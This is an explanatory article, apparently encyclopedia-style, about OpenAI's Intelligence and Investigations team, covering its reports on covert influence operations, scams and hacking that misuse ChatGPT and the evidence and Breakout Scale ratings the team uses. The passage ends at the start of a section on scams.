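# OpenAI's Intelligence and Investigations team and its reports on malicious uses of AI

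## What is OpenAI's investigations team, and what has it published?

OpenAI, the American company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT, has an Intelligence and Investigations team that looks for people using its models to deceive, defraud, hack or spy on others. The team traces suspicious accounts and tries to establish who the users are and what they want. The company then closes the accounts. Since February 2024, it has also published a selection of the cases. Social media companies such as Meta, the owner of Facebook, were already issuing reports of this kind, but OpenAI says it was the first AI lab to do so.

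Most of what the public knows about this work comes from OpenAI, because only the company can see users' ChatGPT prompts and the responses. Outsiders can check the parts of an operation that reached the open internet, such as posts, websites and fake accounts.

Many of the cases are covert influence operations, which OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024) defines as attempts to manipulate public opinion or political outcomes without revealing who is behind them. A public relations firm that praises a government is running such an operation only if it hides its role, for example by posting under invented names. A threat actor is the person or group that investigators hold responsible for malicious activity, such as a military hacking unit, a marketing company or a gang of swindlers. Often investigators cannot name the threat actor and can identify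 only the accounts it uses. When they judge that the same people run several accounts, they call the set a cluster.

A ban only cuts a cluster off from OpenAI's models. The operators keep their websites and their accounts on X or Facebook, and they can try to register again or turn to another company's models. In a public conversation transcribed in OpenAI's *Event Replay* (2025), Ben Nimmo, the team's principal investigator, described an operation whose social media accounts stopped posting for about ten weeks after a ban, then resumed with text that no longer came from OpenAI's models. Some months later Anthropic, a rival AI company, reported that it had caught and banned the same operation.

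### The team and its people

The team existed by February 14, 2024, when OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* listed it alongside the company's Safety, Security and Integrity teams as one of the groups that investigate malicious actors. It is unclear when and how OpenAI set it up. At the forum in October 2025, the host described a dedicated team of analysts, investigators and security engineers who combine OpenAI's own technology with traditional investigative methods.

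OpenAI's undated job advertisements list Intelligence and Investigations under a separate heading from Security. One of them, *Abuse Investigator*, is for a post that covers violent attacks and terrorism, with on-call shifts for urgent threats to life and close work with the policy, legal and integrity teams. So the team's remit is wider than its published series, which concentrates on propaganda, fraud, hacking and surveillance. According to another advertisement, *Technical Intelligence Analyst*, a smaller group within the team called Strategic Intelligence and Analysis monitors and forecasts abuse and geopolitical risk.

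OpenAI's Security department has its own Threat Intelligence team, and *Technical Threat Investigator, Threat Intel Engineering* assigns that team to investigate people who misuse the company's models in cyber operations. A published hacking case may therefore owe as much to Security's work as to that of Intelligence and Investigations.

The reports are also company communications. OpenAI advertised for a *Strategic Narrative and Impact Lead, Intelligence and Investigations* to shape how outsiders and senior leaders understand the team's work, help improve the threat reports, and coordinate messaging with the communications department. It wanted someone who could communicate impact "without overstating findings".

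None of these advertisements names the team's head. Nimmo is its best-known member. He studied medieval languages and literature, then worked as a travel writer and journalist in Eastern Europe, where he encountered Russian influence activity in the Baltic states in the early 2000s. Around 2015 he began teaching himself how Twitter bots worked and wrote guides for other people without a technical background. He co-founded the Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. He was later the first head of investigations at Graphika, a company that analyses online networks, and then spent three years at Meta, where he led global threat intelligence.

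Earlier in his career, Nimmo practised open-source investigation, which uses only publicly available material such as posts, web registrations and archives. In September 2019 he discovered a large Chinese network that buried its political posts in spam, and he named it Spamouflage. He also ran the first big investigation of a network that used computer-generated faces as profile pictures. He recalled that the investigators were alarmed for about a week because their usual method, searching the web for a stolen photograph, no longer worked. Then they noticed that the eyes were in the same position in every picture, and a colleague built a tool to find such faces automatically. At OpenAI, Nimmo brought the same habit of looking for traces of deception, and he could also see the operators' requests to the company's models, which he couldn't see as an outside researcher.

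He said in October 2025 that he had been at OpenAI for a year and a half, so he joined around the spring of 2024, close to the time of the first report and perhaps after it. By the end of May 2024, the press was quoting him as principal investigator.

Nimmo and Michael Flossman wrote the October 2024 report, according to BABL AI's *OpenAI Report Warns of Growing Use of AI* (2024). *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), which announced the next report, lists Nimmo, Zhang, Matthew Richard and Nathaniel Hartley as authors. But the February 2026 announcement and the June and August 2026 reports name only "OpenAI" as author.

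### The first two reports

In February 2024, OpenAI reported that it had closed accounts belonging to five state-affiliated hacking groups after exchanging information with Microsoft's threat intelligence staff. The groups' names follow Microsoft's system, in which a weather word stands for a country.

Two of the groups were Chinese. Charcoal Typhoon looked up companies and security tools, debugged code and wrote text that seemed meant for phishing (messages that trick people into handing over passwords or opening a harmful file). Salmon Typhoon translated technical papers, gathered public information on intelligence agencies and asked how a program can hide on a computer. Crimson Sandstorm, from Iran, wanted help with app and web code and with ways for malware to escape detection. North Korea's Emerald Sleet searched for experts and organisations focused on defence in the Asia-Pacific and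 drafted possible phishing text. Russia's Forest Blizzard researched satellite communication protocols and radar imaging.

OpenAI concluded that its models gave these groups little they could not get from ordinary tools. This agreed with earlier tests in which outside security experts tried to misuse GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. The finding applies only to the models of early 2024. Readers can do little to check it, because OpenAI's post contains no account names, web addresses or sample prompts, and refers readers who want technical detail to Microsoft, which took part in the investigation.

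On May 30, 2024 OpenAI turned to propaganda. It had disrupted five covert influence operations in three months:

- Bad Grammar, a Russian operation that nobody had reported before, worked mainly on Telegram, a messaging service. Its operators used ChatGPT to debug the code for an automated Telegram account and to write short political comments in Russian and English. They aimed at Ukraine, Moldova, the Baltic states and the United States.
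- Doppelganger, also Russian, produced comments in five European languages for X and for the joke-sharing site 9GAG. It translated and edited articles for its websites and turned news articles into Facebook posts.
- Spamouflage, the Chinese network that Nimmo had named, used the models to research public social media activity, to write posts in Chinese, English, Japanese and Korean, and to debug code for databases and websites. Meta had tied it in 2023 to people associated with Chinese law enforcement.
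- The International Union of Virtual Media, an Iranian operation, wrote and translated long articles, headlines and tags for its website.
- STOIC, a commercial company in Israel, generated articles and comments for Instagram, Facebook, X and its own websites. OpenAI named the operation Zero Zeno, after the founder of Stoic philosophy, and explained that it had disrupted the activity and not the company.

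All five operations used the models to write more, and with fewer language mistakes, than their staff could have managed alone. They mixed AI-generated text with posts written by people and memes copied from elsewhere. Some had the models write replies to their own posts to make it look as if they had an audience. They attracted few real people, and OpenAI placed none of the five above 2 on the Breakout Scale, which rates the spread of influence operations from 1 to 6. Level 2 is for operations that are active on several platforms but have not reached genuine communities. WFDD's *In a first, OpenAI removes influence operations* quotes Nimmo as saying that the operators still faced "the old problem of how to get people to fall for it".

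Outsiders could check more of this second report than of the first. It included two web addresses, one for Spamouflage and one for the Iranian operation, and listed the platforms where the material appeared. Researchers outside OpenAI had been following Doppelganger and Spamouflage for years, and some operators had posted ChatGPT's refusals on social media and their own websites. In the same week, Meta reported that several of the covert operations it had recently removed used AI-generated images. Meta's findings support OpenAI's general account but cannot confirm which posts came from OpenAI's models.

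### The series from August 2024

In August 2024 OpenAI banned accounts tied to Storm-2035, an Iranian influence operation that used ChatGPT to write articles and social media comments about the US presidential election, among other subjects. From October the company mostly published collections of cases that covered propaganda, fraud and hacking together. The table lists the series up to October 2026. "At least" means the count includes only individually known cases, so the full number may be higher.

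| Date | Cases | Kinds of abuse |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 1 | Covert influence operation (Iran) |
| October 2024 | At least 2 | Covert influence operations and hacking |
| February 2025 | At least 2 | Surveillance and covert influence, among others |
| June 2025 | 10 | Social engineering (tricking people into giving up information, access or money), cyber espionage, deceptive employment schemes, covert influence operations, scams |
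| October 2025 | At least 5 | Covert influence operations, phishing and malware, scams, plans for surveillance |
| February 2026 | 7, plus a section on romance scams | Four covert influence operations, two scams, one case of "virtual targeting" |
| June 2026 | 2 | Covert influence operations (China) |
| August 2026 | 1 | Covert influence operation (Russia) |
| October 2026 | 2 | Covert influence operations (Russia and Iran) |

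OpenAI's *An update on disrupting deceptive uses of AI* (October 2024) counted more than 20 operations and deceptive networks since January. By October 2025, OpenAI's total since it began public reporting had passed 40 networks. Both figures count only what investigators caught, so they can't show how much abuse there was or whether it was growing. The number of cases in a report is an even weaker guide, because OpenAI chooses which cases to publish.

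The malicious uses OpenAI has reported come from a wider range of countries than the two opening reports might suggest. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), the June collection, includes a scam that probably came from Cambodia, comment spam apparently from the Philippines, and cases with possible links to China, Russia and Iran.

### From collections to single themes

Until February 2026, the typical report was a long document with many short case studies. The next one, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), focused on two clusters, probably Chinese, that had posted about American technology policy. In August, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) was a web page about a single campaign. The October page, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, grouped two operations because both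 hid behind people or institutions that seemed independent. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reported that the Russian operation used a fake research centre and the Iranian one used seven invented journalists.

OpenAI has also republished older cases as separate pages. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) and OpenAI's *Operation "Stop News"* (2025) reprint cases from the October 2025 collection. Both are dated October 1, 2025, some days before the company presented that collection, so that is probably not when the separate pages went up. The page on the cyber operation had headings for the actor, its behaviour, the completions (the text the model returned) and the impact. By August 2026 the headings had changed, and the page had separate parts for "AI activity" and "Non-AI activity".

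The new format gives readers far more detail about each operation. The August 2026 page, for example, explains how investigators checked 36 articles on the campaign's website and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere, and outsiders can repeat that check. But the new format has covered a narrower range of misuse. All five cases from June to October 2026 are influence operations, which doesn't mean that fraud and hacking had declined.

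OpenAI has also changed how it introduces the reports. In 2024 it wrote about safety, transparency and collective defence. In February 2025 Nimmo and colleagues cited the Economic Blueprint, a policy paper OpenAI had issued the month before, and presented the work as part of a larger aim, "democratic AI", which included stopping authoritarian governments from using AI to amass power, control their citizens or threaten other states. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), the announcement of the June report, repeated the passage almost word for word and cited the company's submission to the White House on the government's AI Action Plan. A year later OpenAI defined democratic AI as AI that rests on democratic principles, is subject to "common-sense rules", and helps people with difficult problems while keeping them safe from real harm. It called the opposite "totalitarianism with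 AI characteristics", meaning the use of AI for surveillance, censorship and control.

OpenAI filed all three of these texts under Global Affairs, a heading it also uses for policy matters. The phrase does not appear in the February announcement, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), which OpenAI filed under Security, or on the August 2026 page. It fits a government that plans to track a minority much better than it fits an Israeli company that writes comments for pay or a Cambodian gang that looks for victims by text message.

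## How does the team find an operation, attribute it and rate its effect?

### From a lead to a ban

An investigation starts with a lead, which may come from OpenAI's own monitoring or from another company. OpenAI seldom discloses the source, but it did disclose that Meta provided the lead for No Bell, an influence operation in sub-Saharan Africa described in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), the February collection.

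Investigators found that the ChatGPT account's user wrote mostly in English but sometimes pasted in instructions in Russian, including detailed edits, which the user said came from a manager. The user asked for articles and social media posts about African politics. One article argued that Angola's president deserved the Nobel Peace Prize, and the user told ChatGPT that the article's aim was to antagonise Donald Trump's team. The operation's name, No Bell, refers to this article.

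The investigators then searched for the output online. They found the posts on Facebook pages posing as news outlets in South Africa, Ghana, Kenya and Angola, and the longer articles on real African news sites. Many of the articles carried the byline of Dr Manuel Godsin, who supposedly had a PhD from the University of Bergen. Neither the university's library nor Norway's national research database had any record of him. His photograph also appeared on a Russian legal networking site, on the profile of a law student in St Petersburg.

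OpenAI judged that the account "likely originated in Russia" and closed it. Meta banned the Facebook pages. Vanguard, a Nigerian newspaper, put Meta's total at 37 accounts and 29 pages, and reported that MSN, Microsoft's news portal, had republished some of the articles. OpenAI also passes information to Meta, as it did in the Burke Institute case below. It promises to work with the authorities in scam cases, but describes no referral in the two scam cases in the February collection.

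OpenAI described No Bell under its usual four headings: actor, behavior, completions and impact. The first three resemble "actors, behaviors, content", a scheme the researcher Camille François set out in 2019 so that people would study who was behind a deception and how it worked, as well as its content. "Completions" covers more than "content" because it includes everything a model returns, much of which never reaches an audience. For example, in Trolling Stone, another case from February, several users generated comments about Konstantin Rudnev, an alleged Russian cult leader under arrest in Argentina. One of them also used ChatGPT to translate instructions for a colleague in Pakistan on how many posts to publish a day and how to make fake accounts convincing.

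### What counts as evidence

The best evidence that a ChatGPT user is part of an operation is an exact match between text ChatGPT generated for them and a published post. A Russian-speaking user in Trolling Stone edited an article on October 26, 2025, and it appeared online the next day. Operators sometimes alter the text slightly. In both Trolling Stone and No Bell, they removed the long dashes that many readers take as a sign of AI writing, which left a garbled sentence in one Ghanaian article. But a match doesn't show how the text got from the user to the account that posted it, and outsiders can't repeat the comparison.

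Evidence of users' location is usually weaker. In a case called Silver Lining Playbook, the users of a few accounts drafted emails inviting American state officials and policy analysts to paid consultations. The emails purported to come from Nimbus Hub Consulting, a Hong Kong company. The users wrote their prompts in Simplified Chinese characters, which are standard in mainland China, rather than the Traditional ones normally used in Hong Kong. They worked mostly during mainland business hours and connected through VPNs, which hide a user's location. OpenAI concluded that they were probably on the mainland.

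These clues differ in value. Hong Kong is in the same time zone as the mainland, so the working hours can't distinguish the two. A VPN shows that someone wanted or needed to hide their location, which is true of anyone who uses ChatGPT from a country that OpenAI doesn't serve. The script is weak evidence too, because a mainlander may well work for a firm in Hong Kong. The evidence that the company was a front is better. The emails flattered the recipient, offered generous pay for vague work and tried to move the conversation quickly to a video call, much as intelligence services do when they recruit. OpenAI could not establish whether anyone had sent the emails.

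Some users tell the model what they are doing. The Chinese-speaking operators in OpenAI's *Operation “VAGue Focus”* (2025) described their three supposed news or consulting businesses as fronts for collecting intelligence. They also had ChatGPT translate offers to pay for classified documents. One of their websites, supposedly Turkish, had two stray Traditional Chinese characters in a menu. By the reasoning of *Silver Lining Playbook*, these are evidence against a mainland origin, but they are better evidence that the web designer spoke Chinese than of which country the operation came from.

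Internal documents can reveal even more. A user whom OpenAI linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to polish status reports on "cyber special operations". One report described a rare hashtag as part of this work, and investigators then found the hashtag on several platforms.

Facebook also publicly shows the countries from which some pages are managed, for as long as the pages are online. For No Bell, the list included Russia but also Ukraine, so this evidence needs interpreting too. One of the pages, Kenya Watchtower, was originally called "Farmtown5", which suggests that the operators bought it from someone else.

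### Country, organisation or government

OpenAI attributes most operations only to a country. "Russia-origin" means that the users were in Russia, but it doesn't specify who employed or paid them. The company expresses its confidence in words. It said that parts of the Trolling Stone activity "very likely" originated in Pakistan, Armenia and Uruguay, and that other parts "likely" originated in Argentina and Kazakhstan. OpenAI did not explain the difference, but the three "very likely" countries were the three that appeared in the settings of the operation's Facebook pages.

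American intelligence agencies give the same words fixed meanings. "Likely" means a probability of 55 to 80 percent, and "very likely" means 80 to 95 percent. OpenAI puts no percentages on its judgments in these cases, so readers can tell only that one is firmer than the other.

To attribute an operation to an organisation, investigators need evidence linking the users to that organisation. In the case OpenAI calls Fish Food, the users' output appeared on the channels and website of Rybar, a pro-Russian media network whose name means "fisherman". OpenAI was less specific about who ran Stop News, a Russian operation aimed at Africa and Britain. Its users also made advertisements for unlicensed gambling sites and other businesses. OpenAI considered this consistent with a marketing company that sells propaganda alongside ordinary publicity, but did not name the company.

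Attributing an operation to a government requires evidence that officials carried it out or ordered it. A contractor may have a state client, a private one or both, and its staff may not mention the client to a chatbot. OpenAI described even the user with the status reports only as an individual "associated with Chinese law enforcement".

### The International Burke Institute

The Russian campaign that OpenAI exposed in August 2026 is a good test of these distinctions because journalists and another company have also examined it. The banned accounts promoted the International Burke Institute, which presents itself as a community of experts in Israel. Its main product is a "sovereignty index". According to Šlerka (2026), in *International Burke Institute*, the index covers nearly 200 countries and ranks the United States first, China second, Switzerland third and Russia fourth. This is subtler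 than plain praise of Russia, but the institute's country reports are blunter. One that OpenAI quotes describes France as a safe whose contents were being sold off.

OpenAI said the accounts "very likely" came from Russia. The users wrote in Russian, connected through VPNs and told ChatGPT to remove any linguistic sign that they were Russian. One wrote German posts for a Telegram channel that criticised Ukraine and the German government. Another made logos for a dozen channels aimed at Germany, the United States, France, Poland and Türkiye, and repeatedly asked for summaries in Russian of their activity. Israel has a large Russian-speaking population, so the use of Russian alone would be consistent with a real Israeli institute. It is harder to explain why such an institute would hide signs of Russian or make logos for channels aimed at five other countries. OpenAI published no connection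 or payment records that would settle the matter.

The website offered further clues, although OpenAI's models did not write its articles. One report on Germany mentioned the "Svetofor coalition". Germans call an alliance of Social Democrats, Liberals and Greens a traffic-light coalition, after the parties' colours, and *svetofor* means "traffic light" in Russian and several other Slavic languages. The author apparently drafted the text in one of those languages, though not necessarily Russian, and put it through a translation program.

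Of the 36 articles OpenAI sampled, 34 were copied, which is evidence of deceit but not of the operators' nationality. One, on migration, came from the Migration Policy Institute, an American think tank, but appeared under the name and photograph of Kate Howell, an Australian professor of food chemistry.

Outsiders have confirmed much of the deception. In the *Fortune* magazine report *OpenAI bans pro-Russia ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) found that two of the listed experts had died before the institute existed. Susan Ariel Aaronson, a George Washington University professor whose work was on the site, said she had no association with it. After OpenAI's announcement, the site changed the byline on the migration article to one of the real authors. *Fortune* found nothing on archived copies of the site before October 2025, but OpenAI's sample began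 in September, so either the archive missed some articles or their dates were wrong.

Brandt reported in *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* that the list included at least three current or former experts of her organisation, the Council on Foreign Relations. None had heard of the institute, and UNICEF denied being its partner. A Czech professor told Šlerka the same.

Meta provided the most useful check on the Russian connection. Its *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) says that Meta removed 24 accounts and pages after reviewing information from OpenAI, and that it found links to "actors in Russia". The pages had about 200 followers, and so did the Instagram accounts. The operators had spent about $6,400 on advertisements, paid for mostly in dollars, euros and Guatemalan quetzales. They had also invented analysts and journalists, used AI to generate videos of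 them speaking to the camera, and placed papers by fictitious authors on genuine academic hosting sites. Meta's finding is partly independent support, because Meta started from OpenAI's lead but had its own data on accounts and payments.

The French newspaper *Le Monde* called the institute a "real-fake Israeli think tank" in an article that relied on OpenAI's findings, according to The Jerusalem Post's *OpenAI links Tel Aviv-based think tank to Russian influence operation*. The institute "strongly rejects" the description and says it operates in Israel, publishes original research and keeps a library of other scholars' work with full attribution. It also argues that third-party citations of its work don't prove coordination or funding.

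That last argument is somewhat convincing, since strangers can promote an institute without its knowledge. But they couldn't normally post from its accounts, and OpenAI found ChatGPT's replies on Substack under the institute's name. The defence of the library is hard to reconcile with the food chemist. As Brandt noted, nobody signed the statement, and the institute names no founder or leader.

OpenAI also found traces of a handful of real people in Israel who seemed to have represented the institute at conferences and in article submissions, but it could not determine how they were connected to the users in Russia. Journalists had published a possible explanation in May, three months before OpenAI's report. *Leaked Kremlin Files Reveal Russian Plot to Spread Chaos* (Blau, 2026) described a proposal by the Social Design Agency, the Moscow company that Meta holds responsible for Doppelganger,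 to create an institute in Haifa with three Israeli founders. The institute would give the agency's propaganda a reputable source to quote. The agency budgeted 8.8 million rubles, about $125,000, for the first six months. The leaked documents contained no sign that anyone had set up the proposed institute, and the Burke Institute gives an address in Tel Aviv.

A later joint investigation by VSquare, Delfi Estonia and Shomrim linked the institute's founders to Alexey Martynov, whom the Estonian authorities had suspected of hostile intelligence activity, according to a summary in ipress.ua's *Фальшивий аналітичний центр в Ізраїлі пов'язали з російською пропагандою*. A journalist who had spread the institute's material admitted taking cash for it, then tried to retract the admission. Lyndell and Aronov (2026), in *Write like a 38-year-old Israeli woman*, also connected the institute to a Kremlin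 campaign. The Insider's *Kremlin-linked Israeli “think tank” turns into a boxer-shorts parody* (2026) reports that within hours, joke underwear advertisements featuring the Social Design Agency's founder had replaced the institute's rankings and analyses. Anyone who wants to repeat OpenAI's check of the articles may now need archived copies.

The journalists' evidence therefore links the operation to an organisation as well as a country, and through that organisation possibly to the Russian presidential administration. OpenAI and Meta have not gone that far. Meta's report names the Social Design Agency as responsible for other campaigns, so its more cautious wording about the Burke Institute suggests that Meta's own evidence did not link the institute to the agency.

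### The Breakout Scale

OpenAI rates an influence operation's effect on a scale that its own principal investigator, Nimmo, devised. He presented it in *The Breakout Scale*, a 2020 paper for the Brookings Institution. Investigators rarely know what an operation is trying to achieve, so they can't measure its success directly, but they can see where its material travels. Nimmo therefore based the scale's six categories on evidence that is available as soon as a post appears and that other researchers can check.

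| Category | How far the operation has spread | OpenAI's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One community on one platform | – |
| 2 | One community on several platforms, or several communities on one platform | VAGue Focus (low end, public activity only); Stop News (revised) |
| 3 | Several communities on several platforms | Burke Institute (low end); Fish Food (top end) |
| 4 | Mainstream media amplify it beyond social media | No Bell and Trolling Stone (both low end) |
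| 5 | Celebrities, political candidates or other prominent people amplify it | – |
| 6 | It triggers a policy response or other concrete action, or it calls for violence | – |

Categories 1 to 5 depend on how far an operation spreads. A call for violence puts an operation in Category 6 even if hardly anyone sees it, so the top category is partly a warning of danger.

A single rating for an operation doesn't show how much the reach of its posts varied. In the Fish Food case, a user generated seven tweets with one prompt, and investigators found six of them on X, each posted by a different account. The most successful tweet had over 150,000 views and came from an account with more than 600,000 followers. The least successful had 57 views and came from an account with 827 followers. OpenAI concluded that the size of the following probably mattered more than the fact that AI had written the text.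 The figures support this, but the larger account had about 700 times as many followers and about 2,600 times as many views, so something else helped as well. The sample is also small, and the six tweets had different wording.

The categories don't reflect audience size either. Rybar's main Russian-language Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers, but OpenAI kept Fish Food in Category 3 because it saw no mainstream outlet amplify the operation's content. No Bell's biggest Facebook page had about 3,000 followers, but the operation reached Category 4 because African news sites had published the articles by "Dr Godsin". The evidence doesn't show that No Bell had more influence than Fish Food, despite its higher category.

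Ratings that depend on placements in other outlets can also be wrong. In October 2024 OpenAI put Stop News in Category 3, largely because British websites appeared to have entered "information partnerships" with it. VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign digital interference, and open-source researchers later showed that the partnerships were probably fictional. The operators had exploited technical flaws to add material to the sites without the administrators' knowledge. In 2025 OpenAI said that Category 2 was more appropriate. The correction was possible because the evidence was public. Trolling Stone's Category 4 rating calls for similar caution because it depends on articles in Argentine regional media, and OpenAI could not confirm how those outlets came to accept them.

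The Breakout Scale does not measure persuasion. Analysts can apply it "without having to measure changes in behavior of those targeted", according to Brookings' *Ben Nimmo on influence operations and the Breakout Scale* (2020). This makes the method quick, but a widely seen post may change nobody's mind, and a private message to one official may succeed. For VAGue Focus, OpenAI rated only the public posts and said it had too little evidence to assess the rest. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations*, a 2026 conference paper, proposes a framework that would also cover operations that join communities or build relationships. It cites Anthropic, which called for such a framework in 2025 after finding fake personas that promoted political narratives for paying clients.

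### Boasts and blind spots

When activity leaves no public trace, the main evidence is often what the operators typed, and they may exaggerate to please a boss or win a client. In the Fish Food case, a user had ChatGPT edit or translate sales material for interference campaigns in Africa. The material described local agents, large events and a budget of up to $600,000 a year for the most ambitious project, but OpenAI found no matching activity on the ground. In another case, Date Bait, the scammers' records suggested they took in thousands of dollars a day, which OpenAI also could not verify.

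Investigators also cannot see what operators do after they switch to another company's model. The No Bell user asked ChatGPT for image prompts to use in Google's Gemini. Stop News's operators had ChatGPT write a Russian script, cut it into two-sentence pieces and produce a video prompt for each piece. OpenAI could see them prepare the video but could not identify the service that made it. It knew only that a French caption in the finished video contained a grammatical mistake that was not in ChatGPT's translation.

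## What have the reports found about propaganda, fraud, hacking and surveillance?

### China's "cyber special operations"

OpenAI got its most detailed view of a state propaganda programme from one ChatGPT account, whose user it linked to Chinese law enforcement. In mid-October 2025 the user asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, a Japanese politician who had criticised the state of human rights in Inner Mongolia, in northern China. Takaichi became prime minister later that month.

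The plan had six parts, according to OpenAI's February 2026 collection. Operators would post and amplify negative comments about Takaichi. They would attack her position on immigration, partly by posing as foreign residents and emailing complaints to Japanese politicians from fake accounts. They would also exploit discontent over the cost of living, accuse her of far-right leanings, stir up anger about American tariffs and spread positive comments about life in Inner Mongolia.

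ChatGPT refused to help. At the end of October the user returned and asked the model to polish a status report on the same campaign. The report covered every theme except Inner Mongolia, so the operators had apparently gone ahead without OpenAI's models. The report also mentioned a Japanese hashtag meaning "right-wing symbiont". Investigators found a few posts with this hashtag on X, Blogspot and the artwork site Pixiv from late October onwards. The accompanying memes attacked Takaichi's supposed far-right connections and complained about tariffs.

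This is good evidence because the user proposed the themes before the accounts posted them, and so can't simply have found an existing campaign online and taken credit for it. But hardly anyone saw the posts. One YouTube channel's videos about Takaichi had at most four views each, and the most popular meme on Pixiv had 108. The user reported that platforms had removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts within days, so investigators probably saw only part of it.

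The user's other status reports described operations against Chinese dissidents, some dating back to 2023. OpenAI could match some of these claims to public material.

| What the user described | What OpenAI found |
|---|---|
| A website, the "pro-Japan exhibition hall", with personal information about more than 20 dissidents | A site with that phrase as its logo, which OpenAI had linked to Spamouflage in May 2024 |
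| A false report that the dissident Jie Lijian had died, with an obituary and gravestone photographs | An X account called "Jie Lijian Funeral Committee", which posted an obituary in August 2023 |
| Thousands of abuse reports against the X user Hui Bo, and dozens of lookalike accounts | A restriction on Hui's account and several lookalikes, but no way to see the abuse reports |
| Fake Bluesky accounts in the names of leading dissidents | Five accounts that imitated Hui, all created on December 5, 2024, and smaller batches for two other people |
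| Operators who posed as US immigration officials to intimidate a dissident | No public match |
| Forged US county court documents, meant to make a platform remove content | No public match |
| Use of the Chinese AI models DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5 | No way to confirm it |

These matches vary in strength. Voice of America's Chinese service had reported on the false death in October 2023, and OpenAI had exposed the website, so someone outside the operations could have known about both. The new hashtag is harder to explain that way. One X account also links the campaign against Takaichi to the harassment of dissidents. Its only posts before it attacked her in November 2025 were nine replies, ten months earlier, to Li Ying, a dissident known as "Teacher Li".

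The user claimed that 300 operators in one province worked on these operations, and mentioned equivalent teams in other provinces. Another update listed more than 50,000 posts on over 200 Western platforms. Fewer than 150 of those posts (under 0.3 percent) drew more than 300 shares or comments. OpenAI couldn't check these totals, but the low success rate is easier to believe than the more flattering claims because it makes the operation look bad.

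Harassment only has to reach its target, so it can succeed without a large audience. The user described more than 50 fake accounts that posted hostile comments about a pro-Taiwan X user and sent that person terrorist images. Plain-clothes officers had supposedly put up posters near the homes of a critic's relatives. The user also claimed that some dissidents had posted less or stopped. OpenAI could not verify this, though the accounts of Li, Hui and the pro-Taiwan user were still active at the end of November 2025.

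ChatGPT's known contribution was editing the reports. The public posts OpenAI found did not appear to come from its models, and ChatGPT's refusal did not stop the campaign against Takaichi. The models also refused a later request for personal attacks on Li, according to OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026).

### A false research centre and seven invented journalists

The two operations that OpenAI exposed on October 8, 2026 had more success with real audiences. Dark Clark, the Russian one, ran a "research platform" called the Social Research Center. Antoniuk reports that it claimed to study the Indian diaspora in Latin America and the region's relations with India. Russian operators appear to have controlled it through an invented woman, "Mia Clark". They recruited people in Latin America who did research in good faith, apparently without knowing who employed them. These recruits wrote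 much of the centre's published work themselves. That would have made it harder to expose than the Burke Institute, which published copied articles that investigators could trace to the originals.

The operators mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to an unknown superior. Less often, they used it for fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. Some of these fakes circulated online, and some of the false claims led to fact-checks and official denials. Most of the activity seemed intended to damage Ukraine's reputation, and some to influence politics in Argentina and Bolivia. OpenAI did not attribute the operation to an organisation, but it saw signs of a connection to a Russian group known as Politology or La Compania, reportedly a successor to the influence operations of Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late head of the Wagner mercenary group.

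OpenAI put Dark Clark in Category 5 of the Breakout Scale, its first case at that level, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). The rating came from an incident in Peru. In internal reports, the operators claimed that in May 2026 they had emailed schools in the name of Lima's regional education authority, telling them to hold events about Ukraine that mentioned Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader of the Second World War era. Some Ukrainians admire Bandera as a fighter for independence, but many Poles revile him because his movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews.

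A Peruvian outlet, *Extra*, reported that one school did hold such an event. According to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), a Polish news report about it then prompted a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament to suggest barring people who professed support for Bandera from entering the country. NPR also confirms that OpenAI considered the operation the widest-reaching it had found so far because of this response.

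Press reports confirm the school event and the politician's reaction, but the evidence that the operators sent the email is weaker. That claim comes from the operators themselves, and OpenAI found that they had also taken credit for events they had nothing to do with. The high rating does not imply that AI played a large part, since the operators used ChatGPT mainly to report to their superiors.

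The Iranian operation, Bogus Bylines, used AI for more of its work. The operators used ChatGPT to polish long English articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran and to write pitches to editors under the names of seven invented journalists. Antoniuk reports that OpenAI found nearly 100 articles under these names in about a dozen outlets, dated from July 2025 to October 2026. The output grew after the war began, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026).

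In Bot Mutiny, OpenAI placed the articles in Category 4 because media outlets had published them. It placed a separate stream of English and Persian social media comments in Category 2 because few people responded. OpenAI said the activity looked like the work of a commercial company, which it could not identify.

The placements in the article count varied widely in value. The Middle East Monitor, a British site, published at least 21 articles by four of the invented authors, according to NBC News, as cited by NPR. The site has since removed their author pages. But the American site Daily Kos carried one persona's posts in its community section, where anyone can sign up and staff do not review posts before publication. One outlet had nearly 2 million Facebook followers, though that figure measures only how many people might have seen an article.

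Darren Linvill, who studies online influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that an Iranian operation would have struggled much more a few years ago to write English that legitimate outlets would publish. The operators relied heavily on ChatGPT to polish text and write pitches, which fits his view.

OpenAI had exposed 30 covert influence operations, and concluded from them that operations that get into real media tend to reach further than those that rely on fake social media accounts. The operations' ratings alone can't prove this, because they don't measure audience size. Media placements can also be bought. In a Chinese case called Sponsored Discontent, news sites in Peru, Mexico and Ecuador published anti-American articles, and OpenAI found at least one labeled "sponsored".

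Plenty of evidence shows that fake accounts often talk mainly to one another. In Sneer Review, a probable Chinese operation, a TikTok video falsely accused the Pakistani activist Mahrang Baloch of appearing in a pornographic film. Nimmo and colleagues counted 220 comments that the network had generated about the video, more than the 199 it displayed.

### How the scams work

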